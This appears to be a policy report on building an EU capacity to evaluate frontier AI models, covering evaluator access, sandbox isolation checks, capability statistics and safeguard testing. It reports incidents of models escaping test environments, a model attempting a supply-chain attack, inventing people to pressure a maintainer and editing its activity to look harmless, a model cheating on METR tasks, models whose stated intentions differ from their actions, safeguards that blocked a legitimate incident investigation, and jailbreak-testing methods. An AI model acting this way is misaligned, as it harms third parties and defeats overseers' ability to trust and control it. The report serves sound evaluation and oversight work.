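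The strongest reason to embed evaluators is that some dangerous events happen outside any external test. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told journalists in November 2026 that AI companies report incidents to the AI Office, but that the Office lacks an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. An embedded evaluator with access to incident records and monitoring systems could answer such questions without the Office having to ask the companies.

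Embedded evaluators could also observe decisions that a finished report omits or mentions only briefly. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. Martino Lena calls this defensible, but stresses that it is a choice about which error to prefer. OpenAI disclosed this choice, but an embedded evaluator could find out which others it did not disclose and what results different choices would have produced.

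The main danger is capture, in which overseers gradually adopt the outlook of the company they are supposed to check. An embedded evaluator depends on the company's employees for explanations, may become friends with them, and may hope for a job there. The company also decides what counts as a serious incident or a passed test. Martino Lena argues that extra experts still grade models against standards the providers set. An evaluator who works with those standards every day may stop questioning them.

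In its call for the January 2027 workshop, the European Commission asks about several possible remedies, including cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. It asks what evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a company might delay or redact a report, and whether the report should indicate what is missing and whether that affects the conclusions. It also asks who should grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and whether they should hear in advance about new training methods. Participants are to submit proposals, which the AI Office will combine into one document for discussion.

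The right to publish a list of access requests that the company refused would be a particularly useful minimum. The list would reveal no trade secrets if its entries were general enough, and readers could tell from a long list that the evaluator's view was incomplete. Rotating evaluators would also help, but they may need months to understand a company's systems, so replacing them too often would lose much of the benefit of embedding them.

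Under the earlier estimate, the capacity would have 25 people to evaluate models, which limits what it could do. Placing two full-time evaluators at each of five providers would take up ten of them, and doing so at 15 providers would require 30 people, more than the whole team. Regular visits would take less staff time. If two people spent two weeks per quarter at each of 15 providers, the work would take 240 person-weeks a year, or a little over five full-time posts.

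Visits would miss some of what a permanent presence might catch, but visitors who could read incident records going back to their last visit would probably find most of the serious cases. Under Article 92, the Commission can demand employee-level access for an evaluation with a stated purpose, but it has no obvious basis for keeping people inside a company indefinitely.

### Protecting the model and the company's secrets

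An evaluator with good access holds valuable and dangerous material. A login to a version without safeguards could help whoever holds it to hack or make a weapon. Transcripts may describe unfixed software flaws. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities it returns. An evaluator that works for several companies may also accidentally pass on to one what it learned from another.

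Charnock and colleagues expect that companies can mostly control these risks with measures that other industries already use. Accounts can expire automatically at the end of a test. Each person can have access only to what their task requires, and an audit trail can record who opened which file. Companies can show the most sensitive documents in a reading room on their own premises. The simplest way to protect the model itself is to leave it on the company's servers and let the evaluators work through a special interface. A leak at the capacity would then expose test results and logins, but not the weights, and the company could cancel the logins.

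More elaborate technology could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. A secure enclave, for example, is a sealed part of a computer that can run a private test on a private model without showing either side the other's material. These tools are still too inefficient and cumbersome for routine use on large models, so in its first years the capacity will have to rely mainly on contracts, vetted staff and locked rooms.

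The law already requires the European Commission to assess an expert's security procedures before appointing them to a regulatory evaluation. The Commission can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy also applies to these experts. A company that volunteers for an evaluation would have to rely on its contract with the capacity for similar protection.

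The timetable should account for these requirements. ENISA could not use Anthropic's offer immediately because the EU still had to work out how to receive the model securely. The Commission could help the capacity avoid a similar delay by using the call for applications to request a finished security plan, including vetted staff and a standard confidentiality agreement. Ideally, an outside team would try to break into the capacity's systems before the first provider gave it access to a model.

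Security also creates work for the provider's engineers, who must set up the special interface, supervise visits and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. A single contact person at each company would reduce this burden. A standard set of terms would help more, since lawyers would not have to start again with every model.

### When a test reaches the outside world

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test and into Hugging Face while searching for the solution to their exercise. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx. ECO reported that more than 700 agents took part, and Business Standard reported that agents had been coordinating on message boards for months before anyone noticed.

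The three cases that Anthropic found in its own records had a more ordinary cause. Someone had misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet. The models then got into real systems through weak passwords or pages that required no login. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic said that four of its models had reached the open internet in misconfigured tests. The Next Web reported that one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

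Anthropic's review covered more than 140,000 test runs, so three cases amount to roughly one in 47,000. At that rate, the capacity would break into about four organisations a year if it carried out the 200,000 annual runs estimated earlier. The comparison is rough, because many of the capacity's runs would have nothing to do with hacking and it can learn from Anthropic's mistakes, but it would often test models with their safeguards removed. Even one break-in could end the capacity's work, since providers would hesitate to send it another model.

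If the Commission used its power to switch off a provider's logging during a test on the provider's servers, the provider might not notice a model escaping. The logs can reveal that a model is contacting a computer it should not be able to reach. They also help protect the provider's secrets from the evaluators, but they do not keep the evaluators' questions confidential. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so it could leave alarms for outgoing connections in place while disabling the logs that record questions and answers. The Commission would also need complete logs of its own.

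### Checks before a test starts

The 2026 cases suggest that an evaluator should verify that its test environment is actually isolated before it lets a model attempt a dangerous task. Good intentions and a correct network diagram are not enough, because Anthropic's environments were also supposed to be isolated.

1. Try to get out. A person or a simple program inside the test environment should attempt to reach the internet by every available route. The evaluator should repeat this after each change to the configuration, since a single wrong setting can undo an earlier check.
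2. Assume that the barrier has a flaw. The OpenAI models got through one that nobody knew about. A second barrier, built with different software and under separate control, should still stop the model if the first fails. For the most capable models, the evaluator can use computers with no physical connection to the outside.
3. Remove anything real. The simulated hospital should not share a name or web address with an actual one, and the environment should contain no working passwords or access keys. A model that gets out would then at least carry nothing that opens a real system.
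4. State the limits of the task. The instructions should name the systems that the model may attack and forbid all others. This will not contain a model that ignores instructions, but it makes a violation easier to recognise.
5. Watch the test as it runs. Anthropic discovered its cases by going back over old records. An automatic alarm should stop every run at the first unexpected connection, and the logs should sit where the model cannot alter them. If several agents work at once, the evaluator must also monitor how they communicate.
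6. Name the person who can stop the test. That person should be on duty whenever the model is running, nights and weekends included, and should not need the provider's permission.
7. Settle who does what after an escape. If the provider hosts the model, the capacity designs the task and a contractor runs the simulated network, each may assume that another has checked the connections. One of them should sign for the whole set-up.

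The last check requires legal as well as technical measures. Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Action Plan sets no such duty for the capacity, which might be the first to know. The capacity's contracts should therefore require it to alert the victim, the provider and the AI Office immediately, and no confidentiality clause should prevent this. The contracts should also specify who pays for the damage, so the capacity may need insurance.

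A trial run with an older, weaker model would test most of these arrangements at little risk. The evaluator could make an opening in the inner barrier, keep the outer one closed, and see how quickly the alarm goes off and whether the person on duty responds. If the model gets through the inner barrier unnoticed, the evaluator should fix the monitoring before connecting a stronger model.

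## Measuring dangerous capabilities

Once evaluators have a secure test environment and a suitable version of the model, they must decide what to measure. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators can test for some of these far better than for others. Even a good test can mislead if they run it too few times, give the model too little computing time or set the scoring rules after the test.

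### What the tests for each risk measure

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, evaluators assess whether a model makes an attack much easier or much more harmful. The cheapest method is to ask the model questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers expert knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) points out that such benchmarks do not capture manual skill or how well a beginner can use a model's advice. Human uplift studies, which compare people with and without the model, can capture both. But asking participants to make a real weapon would be unethical, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes.

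Evaluators test hacking skills by letting the model attack a real computer system in a closed environment. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must combine many such steps to take over a simulated network. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, calls this field quite mature. Most of these tests leave out the people who defend a network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, add that tests of attack alone also do not account for the help defenders get from AI.

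Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, but this ability is at most a precondition for loss of control. A model that can work alone for a week may still follow an instruction to stop that a less capable model would ignore.

Harmful manipulation means distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to persuade another to send it money. OpenDeception simulates telephone fraud and emotional deception. Such simulations leave out real victims, contact that lasts for months and the effect of reaching millions of people at once. Hong and colleagues note that randomised trials of political persuasion already exist. Similar trials would provide better evidence than a conversation between two models.

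Vanschoren thinks the tests for loss of control and manipulation are at an early stage. If the planned EU capacity gave each of the four risks a single grade, readers might trust a weak manipulation test as much as a strong hacking test. It would be better to state what each test left out next to its grade.

### A simulated network attack

"The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a good public example of a cyber evaluation. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack on the network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

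An evaluation of this kind starts with a threat scenario. In this one, attackers have already got into a small company's network, perhaps with a stolen password, and use a model to carry out the rest of the attack. The institute gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, so the result is no evidence on whether the model could get in by itself or would attack without instructions.

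The evaluators then identify the capability that would make the scenario dangerous. A model that can exploit individual flaws is useful to skilled criminals. To replace their expertise, it would have to explore the network, choose targets and connect dozens of steps without losing track. Capture-the-flag exercises test these skills separately, so the institute built a task that requires all of them.

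The task has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The network has no active defenders and lacks some security tools that real companies often have, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. One network is also a small sample. The institute has a second range, Cooling Tower, focused on the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

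A human baseline helps readers judge how hard a task is. The institute's figure of 20 hours of human work for The Last Ones is an estimate, not a measured time. In a separate suite of shorter hacking tasks, it timed experts on more than a third and relied on estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The model's success would be more impressive if a good hacker needed 40 hours for the range than if they needed ten. The capacity could pay three professionals to attempt each of its ranges. At €100 an hour, three 20-hour attempts would cost €6,000, which seems cheap for a number that a regulator may rely on.

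### How hard to push the model

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do. They can write better instructions, add tools, retrain the model or let it work for longer. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches both what the relevant attackers could achieve and the way customers will probably use the model.

AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in each attempt at The Last Ones. The model was still making progress at that limit, so its score is a lower bound. On the shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do.

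*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such limits matter. The researchers tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added existing results from the institute's hacking tests. The models got between ten and a thousand times as many tokens as usual. When an attempt grew too long for a model's memory, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could also revise its answer up to 999 times. In half of the main experiment's attempts, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

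More tokens helped considerably in hacking and advanced mathematics, but less in some other fields. The newer models usually scored higher at the large limits, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A token limit that was ample for last year's model can therefore hide much of this year's improvement. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

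The way evaluators divide up the tokens also matters. Many short attempts worked best on questions that a model can answer without tools, and less well on tasks where it has to build on earlier steps, such as a network attack. Telling the model whether it has succeeded is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a login worked, but less so for a biology question, where a wrong answer may be discovered only after weeks in the laboratory.

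No single budget is correct, because a teenager and an intelligence service can afford different amounts of computing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of as one number. The capacity could, for instance, publish what a model achieves for €10, €100 and €1,000 per attempt. The €10 result would indicate how many people could misuse the model, and the €1,000 result would indicate what a well-funded group could do with it.

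Some developers already give models longer or repeated attempts at test tasks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' published methods with the Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons tests, whether at least one of five attempts succeeded.

### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts with each version are too few to conclude that the newer one is twice as good.

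A model's results vary between attempts, so ten attempts at a task are a sample of what it would do over thousands. After 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, a set of ten attempts would produce three or more successes only about once in 40 times, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

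Comparing the two versions directly is no more conclusive. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least as uneven as three to six would occur about 37% of the time. Researchers normally want that figure below 5% before they claim a difference.

The number of attempts needed depends on how large the real difference is. The table shows how many attempts are needed with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming that the older version succeeds 30% of the time.

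| True success rate of the newer version | Attempts needed with each version |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13 |
| 60% | 49 |
| 45% | 176 |
| 40% | 376 |

If the true rates are 30% and 60%, the institute would have needed about five times as many attempts as it made. At an assumed average price of €5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens costs €500, so 49 attempts cost about €24,500. That is roughly an eighth of the €200,000 for model usage in the earlier estimate of the cost of evaluating one model. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take nearly all of the €200,000.

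More attempts on the same network would also not measure how the model does on other networks. For most purposes, ten attempts on each of five networks would be more useful than fifty on one. Fifty attempts on one network make sense mainly for testing whether a new version of the model has improved.

The April version completed the attack three times, which is still enough to prove that it could. The newer version is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator could report this to the AI Office, but should give the intervals and not claim that the success rate had doubled.

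Paskov and colleagues warned in 2024 that tests with too few runs can miss real capabilities or exaggerate others. Missing a capability is usually the more serious mistake for a safety evaluator, and it is easy to make with a small sample because a real improvement is hard to prove.

### How scoring rules change the result

If AISI counted only complete attacks, a model that stopped at step 31 would score the same as one that stopped at step 1, so it also counts the steps completed. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Some steps are harder than others, however, so a model that completes 22 has not necessarily done two-thirds of the work.

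Scoring is harder still when a model breaks the rules of the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of programming tasks. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model itself can run. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

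METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours but removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The trade site R&D World reported a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for this last estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

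How evaluators should score cheating depends on what they want to learn. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure, but the right rule for security tests is less obvious. A model that takes over a simulated network through a flaw the designers overlooked has shown a skill that real attackers want, while one that reads the answer from a file left open by mistake has shown much less. Evaluators should decide before the test which shortcuts count as success, read the suspicious attempts themselves, and publish the results under each scoring rule if they differ widely.

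More long tasks would have made METR's estimate less sensitive to a few disputed attempts. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The EU capacity could limit such a review to trade secrets and security risks, so that a company cannot use it to influence how evaluators present a disputed score.

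The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report. If a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, five samples have only a 23% chance of including at least one such attempt. The Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a high or low score depends on how someone classified the attempts.

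### Comparing the score with a threshold

Evaluators should compare the score with a threshold set before the test. Otherwise a company that dislikes the result can decide afterwards that it is not alarming. Under the Code, signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

AISI published its results for The Last Ones without a threshold, so the one used here is invented. Suppose a provider has promised stronger safeguards for any model that would complete the range in at least 20% of attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is above the threshold, but its true rate could be as low as 7%. The provider could argue that nobody has proved that the model reached the threshold. With a safety margin, the provider would instead have to show that the model probably has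 not reached it.

A few failed attempts are not enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and the chance of it failing every attempt drops below 5% only at 14 attempts. A provider's framework should specify the number of attempts as well as the success rate, because a company that ran only three attempts could easily miss a dangerous capability.

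A threshold for single attempts can also be the wrong measure. If attackers can try ten times without penalty, a model that succeeds 30% of the time gives them a 97% chance of at least one success. At a 7% success rate, the chance is still about 50%. With active defenders, the first failed attempt might expose the attackers and end the operation. On an undefended range, it makes sense to set the threshold for several attempts together.

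Providers define their own tiers, so the same score could trigger safeguards at one company and not at another. The capacity could publish non-binding reference thresholds for its own tests, and the AI Office could then ask a provider with a more lenient tier to explain the difference.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A cyber range can show what a model does by itself, but making a virus takes a person at a laboratory bench, so a test of that capability has to include people. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026.

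The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly selected 77 to have access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the procedures. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

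The participants worked on harmless tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

This null result does not mean that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% and 40%. With only nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting even a fairly large effect.

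The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual level of significance. The group with the models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

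The trial does show that high scores on biology questions can exaggerate how much a model helps beginners. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for advice.

The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. The most recent models it included were GPT-5, added about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1, added in the last week. Better models could well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and more experienced users could ask better questions. Manual skill may improve more slowly. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and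 it did not cover trained scientists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

A similar result in cybersecurity went out of date within a year. RAND gave people chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours for a set of hacking exercises, and found no statistically significant benefit. In 2026 Sperisen and colleagues gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a user's computer. With simple instructions and minimal supervision, the models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Biology may not change as fast, because software can do the hacking for a novice but cannot do the physical lab work. Still, the capacity should report the date and the models' names with every null result.

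Repeating the biology trial would be expensive. At full attendance, 153 people would spend almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory, and paying them €20 an hour would cost about €480,000. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, detecting a doubling of that rate would take around 350 people in each group (calculated as in the table above). That would raise the pay alone to about €2.2 million. Measuring how far people get through each procedure would need fewer participants, since everyone would provide some evidence.

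An eight-week trial also does not fit into the month or so before a release. The capacity could run one every year or two with models already on the market, check which quick tests best predict the results, and then use those tests on unreleased models.

### Which models to test in depth

The capacity cannot run the full set of tests on every model. Vanschoren's study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre mainly concerns how to decide whether a model belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, but the same approach could help evaluators choose which models to prioritise. The Centre published the study as an outside expert's opinion, not as Commission policy.

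The "dual-trigger" framework has one trigger for what a model can do and another for how readily it does harmful things. The first is based on general benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and the second on safety benchmarks, which test, for example, the model's responses to dangerous requests and its tendency to deceive. A model could have unremarkable general scores and still be unusually willing or able to help with an attack.

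The tests would come in two tiers. All general-purpose models would go through cheap capability tests and short checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a threshold, and any intended for sensitive fields such as medicine or critical infrastructure, would then go through deeper tests for specific risks. A multidisciplinary group of experts would set the threshold.

The safety trigger has two weaknesses. Many models fail more than 10% of the tests in AILuminate, a safety benchmark that Vanschoren describes, so a strict limit could cover many ordinary models that pose no risk on a European scale. And since the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, a weak model that behaves unsafely may not belong in the strictest legal class.

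The idea seems better as a way to allocate the capacity's time. A short first round could cover 30 or 40 models a year and leave the in-depth tests for about ten of them. The evaluators should still choose a few of the others at random and test them in depth. If one turned out to be dangerous, they would know that the first round was missing something.

### Tests that models outgrow

Any such selection requires tests that still distinguish between models. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and hacking tests now reach that point quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. It also solved the six longest tasks in AISI's separate suite on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that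 AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

By May 2026, versions of Mythos Preview had also completed both ranges.

When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it is saturated and cannot measure how much further any of them could go. Two models can then look equally dangerous when they are not. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that sceptics played down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The sceptics might be right, but equal scores are not good evidence for their view if both models are near the maximum.

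The simplest remedy is to write harder tests more often. Vanschoren suggests reviewing safety benchmarks every six months, but that may be too slow for hacking. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the best models have since exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length grows about 2.4 times in six months, so a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours would need one of about 29 hours at the next review to keep up.

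Longer tasks are also harder to check against human experts, because few professionals will spend a week on a test. Adding active defenders is probably a better way to make a range harder, and AISI and Sperisen et al. both recommend it. It also makes the test more realistic, because the model has to avoid detection. But these tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Two evaluators with different defenders could reach different conclusions about the same model, so they would have to agree on a standard team or use automated defences that both can run.

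The earlier estimate sets aside 15 people to build and repair tests, and their work would therefore be permanent. They could keep a few old tests to follow the trend, and work on replacements before models solve the current ones. When a model reaches the top of a scale, the evaluators should report its score as a minimum and tell the AI Office that they no longer have a test hard enough to find the model's limit.

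## Testing safeguards and how models behave

A model can get the top score on every hacking test and still pose little risk to the public if its safeguards stop attackers from using its hacking skills and it does not attack anything on its own initiative.

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The newer model's median run cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). This is a strong capability result, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position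 than AISI had intended. A real attacker would also have to get past the safeguards, break into the network from outside and avoid detection. The result also doesn't indicate whether either model would attack a network without being told to.

Evaluators need evidence about both safeguards and model behaviour. The Action Plan asks the planned EU capacity to evaluate safeguards. It does not list behaviour as a separate task, but providers must assess the risk of loss of control, and nobody can judge that risk from capability scores alone.

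### Planning a safeguard test

AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. In May it added an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Whatever the method, the evaluators and the provider have to settle several points before the test starts.

Testing safeguards first requires a claim that a test could refute. "Our model is safe" is too vague. A usable claim would be that an attacker with a paid account needs at least 100 hours of skilled work to find a general way around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with hacking. The claim should cover all the safeguards together, because an attacker faces the refusals, filters and account bans at once.

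The claim also has to specify the attacker. A teenager with one account is easier to stop than a criminal group with hundreds. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one that anyone can retrain, can run it without the provider's filters, so only safeguards built into the model itself still matter. In October 2026 AISI reported that one such safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models, was effective but might not last if someone trains the model further.

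The next factor is the effort allowed, which covers the number of testers, their hours, their tools and the number of accounts they can use. Human effort alone is no longer enough, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems. A test without automated attacks could therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

The share of dangerous requests that a model refuses is a poor main measure of its safeguards. A model that refuses 99% of them may still have one weakness that lets users get answers to the rest. Testers therefore often measure how long it takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way to bypass a model's safety rules. They should also score the quality of the answers they obtain, since an answer that was hard to extract may be worse than what the model would give without safeguards.

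If the testers find nothing, what they can conclude still depends on how many hours they searched. If each hour of work has the same chance of success, 150 hours without success shows, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the average time to success is at least about 50 hours. Supporting a claim of at least 100 hours would take about 300 hours without success, which would cost €30,000 at €100 an hour. The assumption is crude, since testers learn as they go, but using it prevents a provider from presenting one week of unsuccessful testing as proof.

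An average of 100 hours can also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a hundred skilled people can put in that much time in a single hour. If one of them publishes a method, the others can copy it within minutes. The report should cover how easily others could reuse any method the testers found.

Safeguards can also be too strict. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026, the safeguards of American models hindered its work, and it used a Chinese model instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A good test therefore includes legitimate requests, such as questions from a hospital's security team about an intrusion, and counts how many the safeguards block.

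After a failure, the provider fixes the weakness and the evaluators test again. They should try close variants of the original attack as well as the attack itself, because the fix may stop only the original. Some of the testers should be new, so that they do not just repeat the earlier approaches. The evaluators should also repeat the legitimate requests, in case the fix blocks too much. The count of testing hours restarts from zero, since the earlier hours were spent on a different set of safeguards.

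### From minutes to several hours

The best-known public result comes from AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

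The difference is hard to explain by luck, even if each figure came from a single search. If both models were equally hard to break, and again assuming a constant chance of success per hour, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only about one in 41 cases.

Several hours may not be enough. It is about one working day for a specialist, which would deter a casual user but hardly a criminal group. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that protection varied widely. A provider can cite the 40-fold improvement as evidence about its own model only if that model was the one tested.

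### 122 runs with internet access

Evaluators test safeguards by trying to make the model do harm, and test behaviour by giving it a legitimate task and watching for harmful actions that nobody asked for. AISI obtained some of the most striking evidence of such unrequested actions by accident.

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. These included 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

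The most serious sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others rely on. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the activity only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and it then stopped all the runs within an hour.

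The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to succeed. The instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

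The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He is right that the set-up made the attacks possible, and a better one would have prevented them. But nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, and some of them acted outside the permitted limits even when they had instructions that would have let them solve the task as intended.

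The incident proves that such behaviour can occur, but the figures are much weaker evidence of how often it does. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The figures therefore do not reliably rank the two models or predict what they would do in ordinary use.

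### Asking the model is not enough

AISI later reconstructed the worst run in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). In long runs, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 new pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

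With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued working without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section to the summary that forbade the attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, although for some the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Mythos 5 also justified its attacks with poor reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, even though many human programmers keep such files.

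A provider learns little by asking its model whether it would attack a stranger and getting a reassuring answer. The EU capacity would have to watch models carry out long, difficult tasks, which costs far more than asking them questions.

### Simulated attacks that nobody had asked for

AISI also used the incident to design a test that it could repeat safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. In each scenario, the model had to solve a hacking exercise after its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. There was no real internet access, and another model, Claude Opus 5, made up the replies of every computer and person that the tested model contacted.

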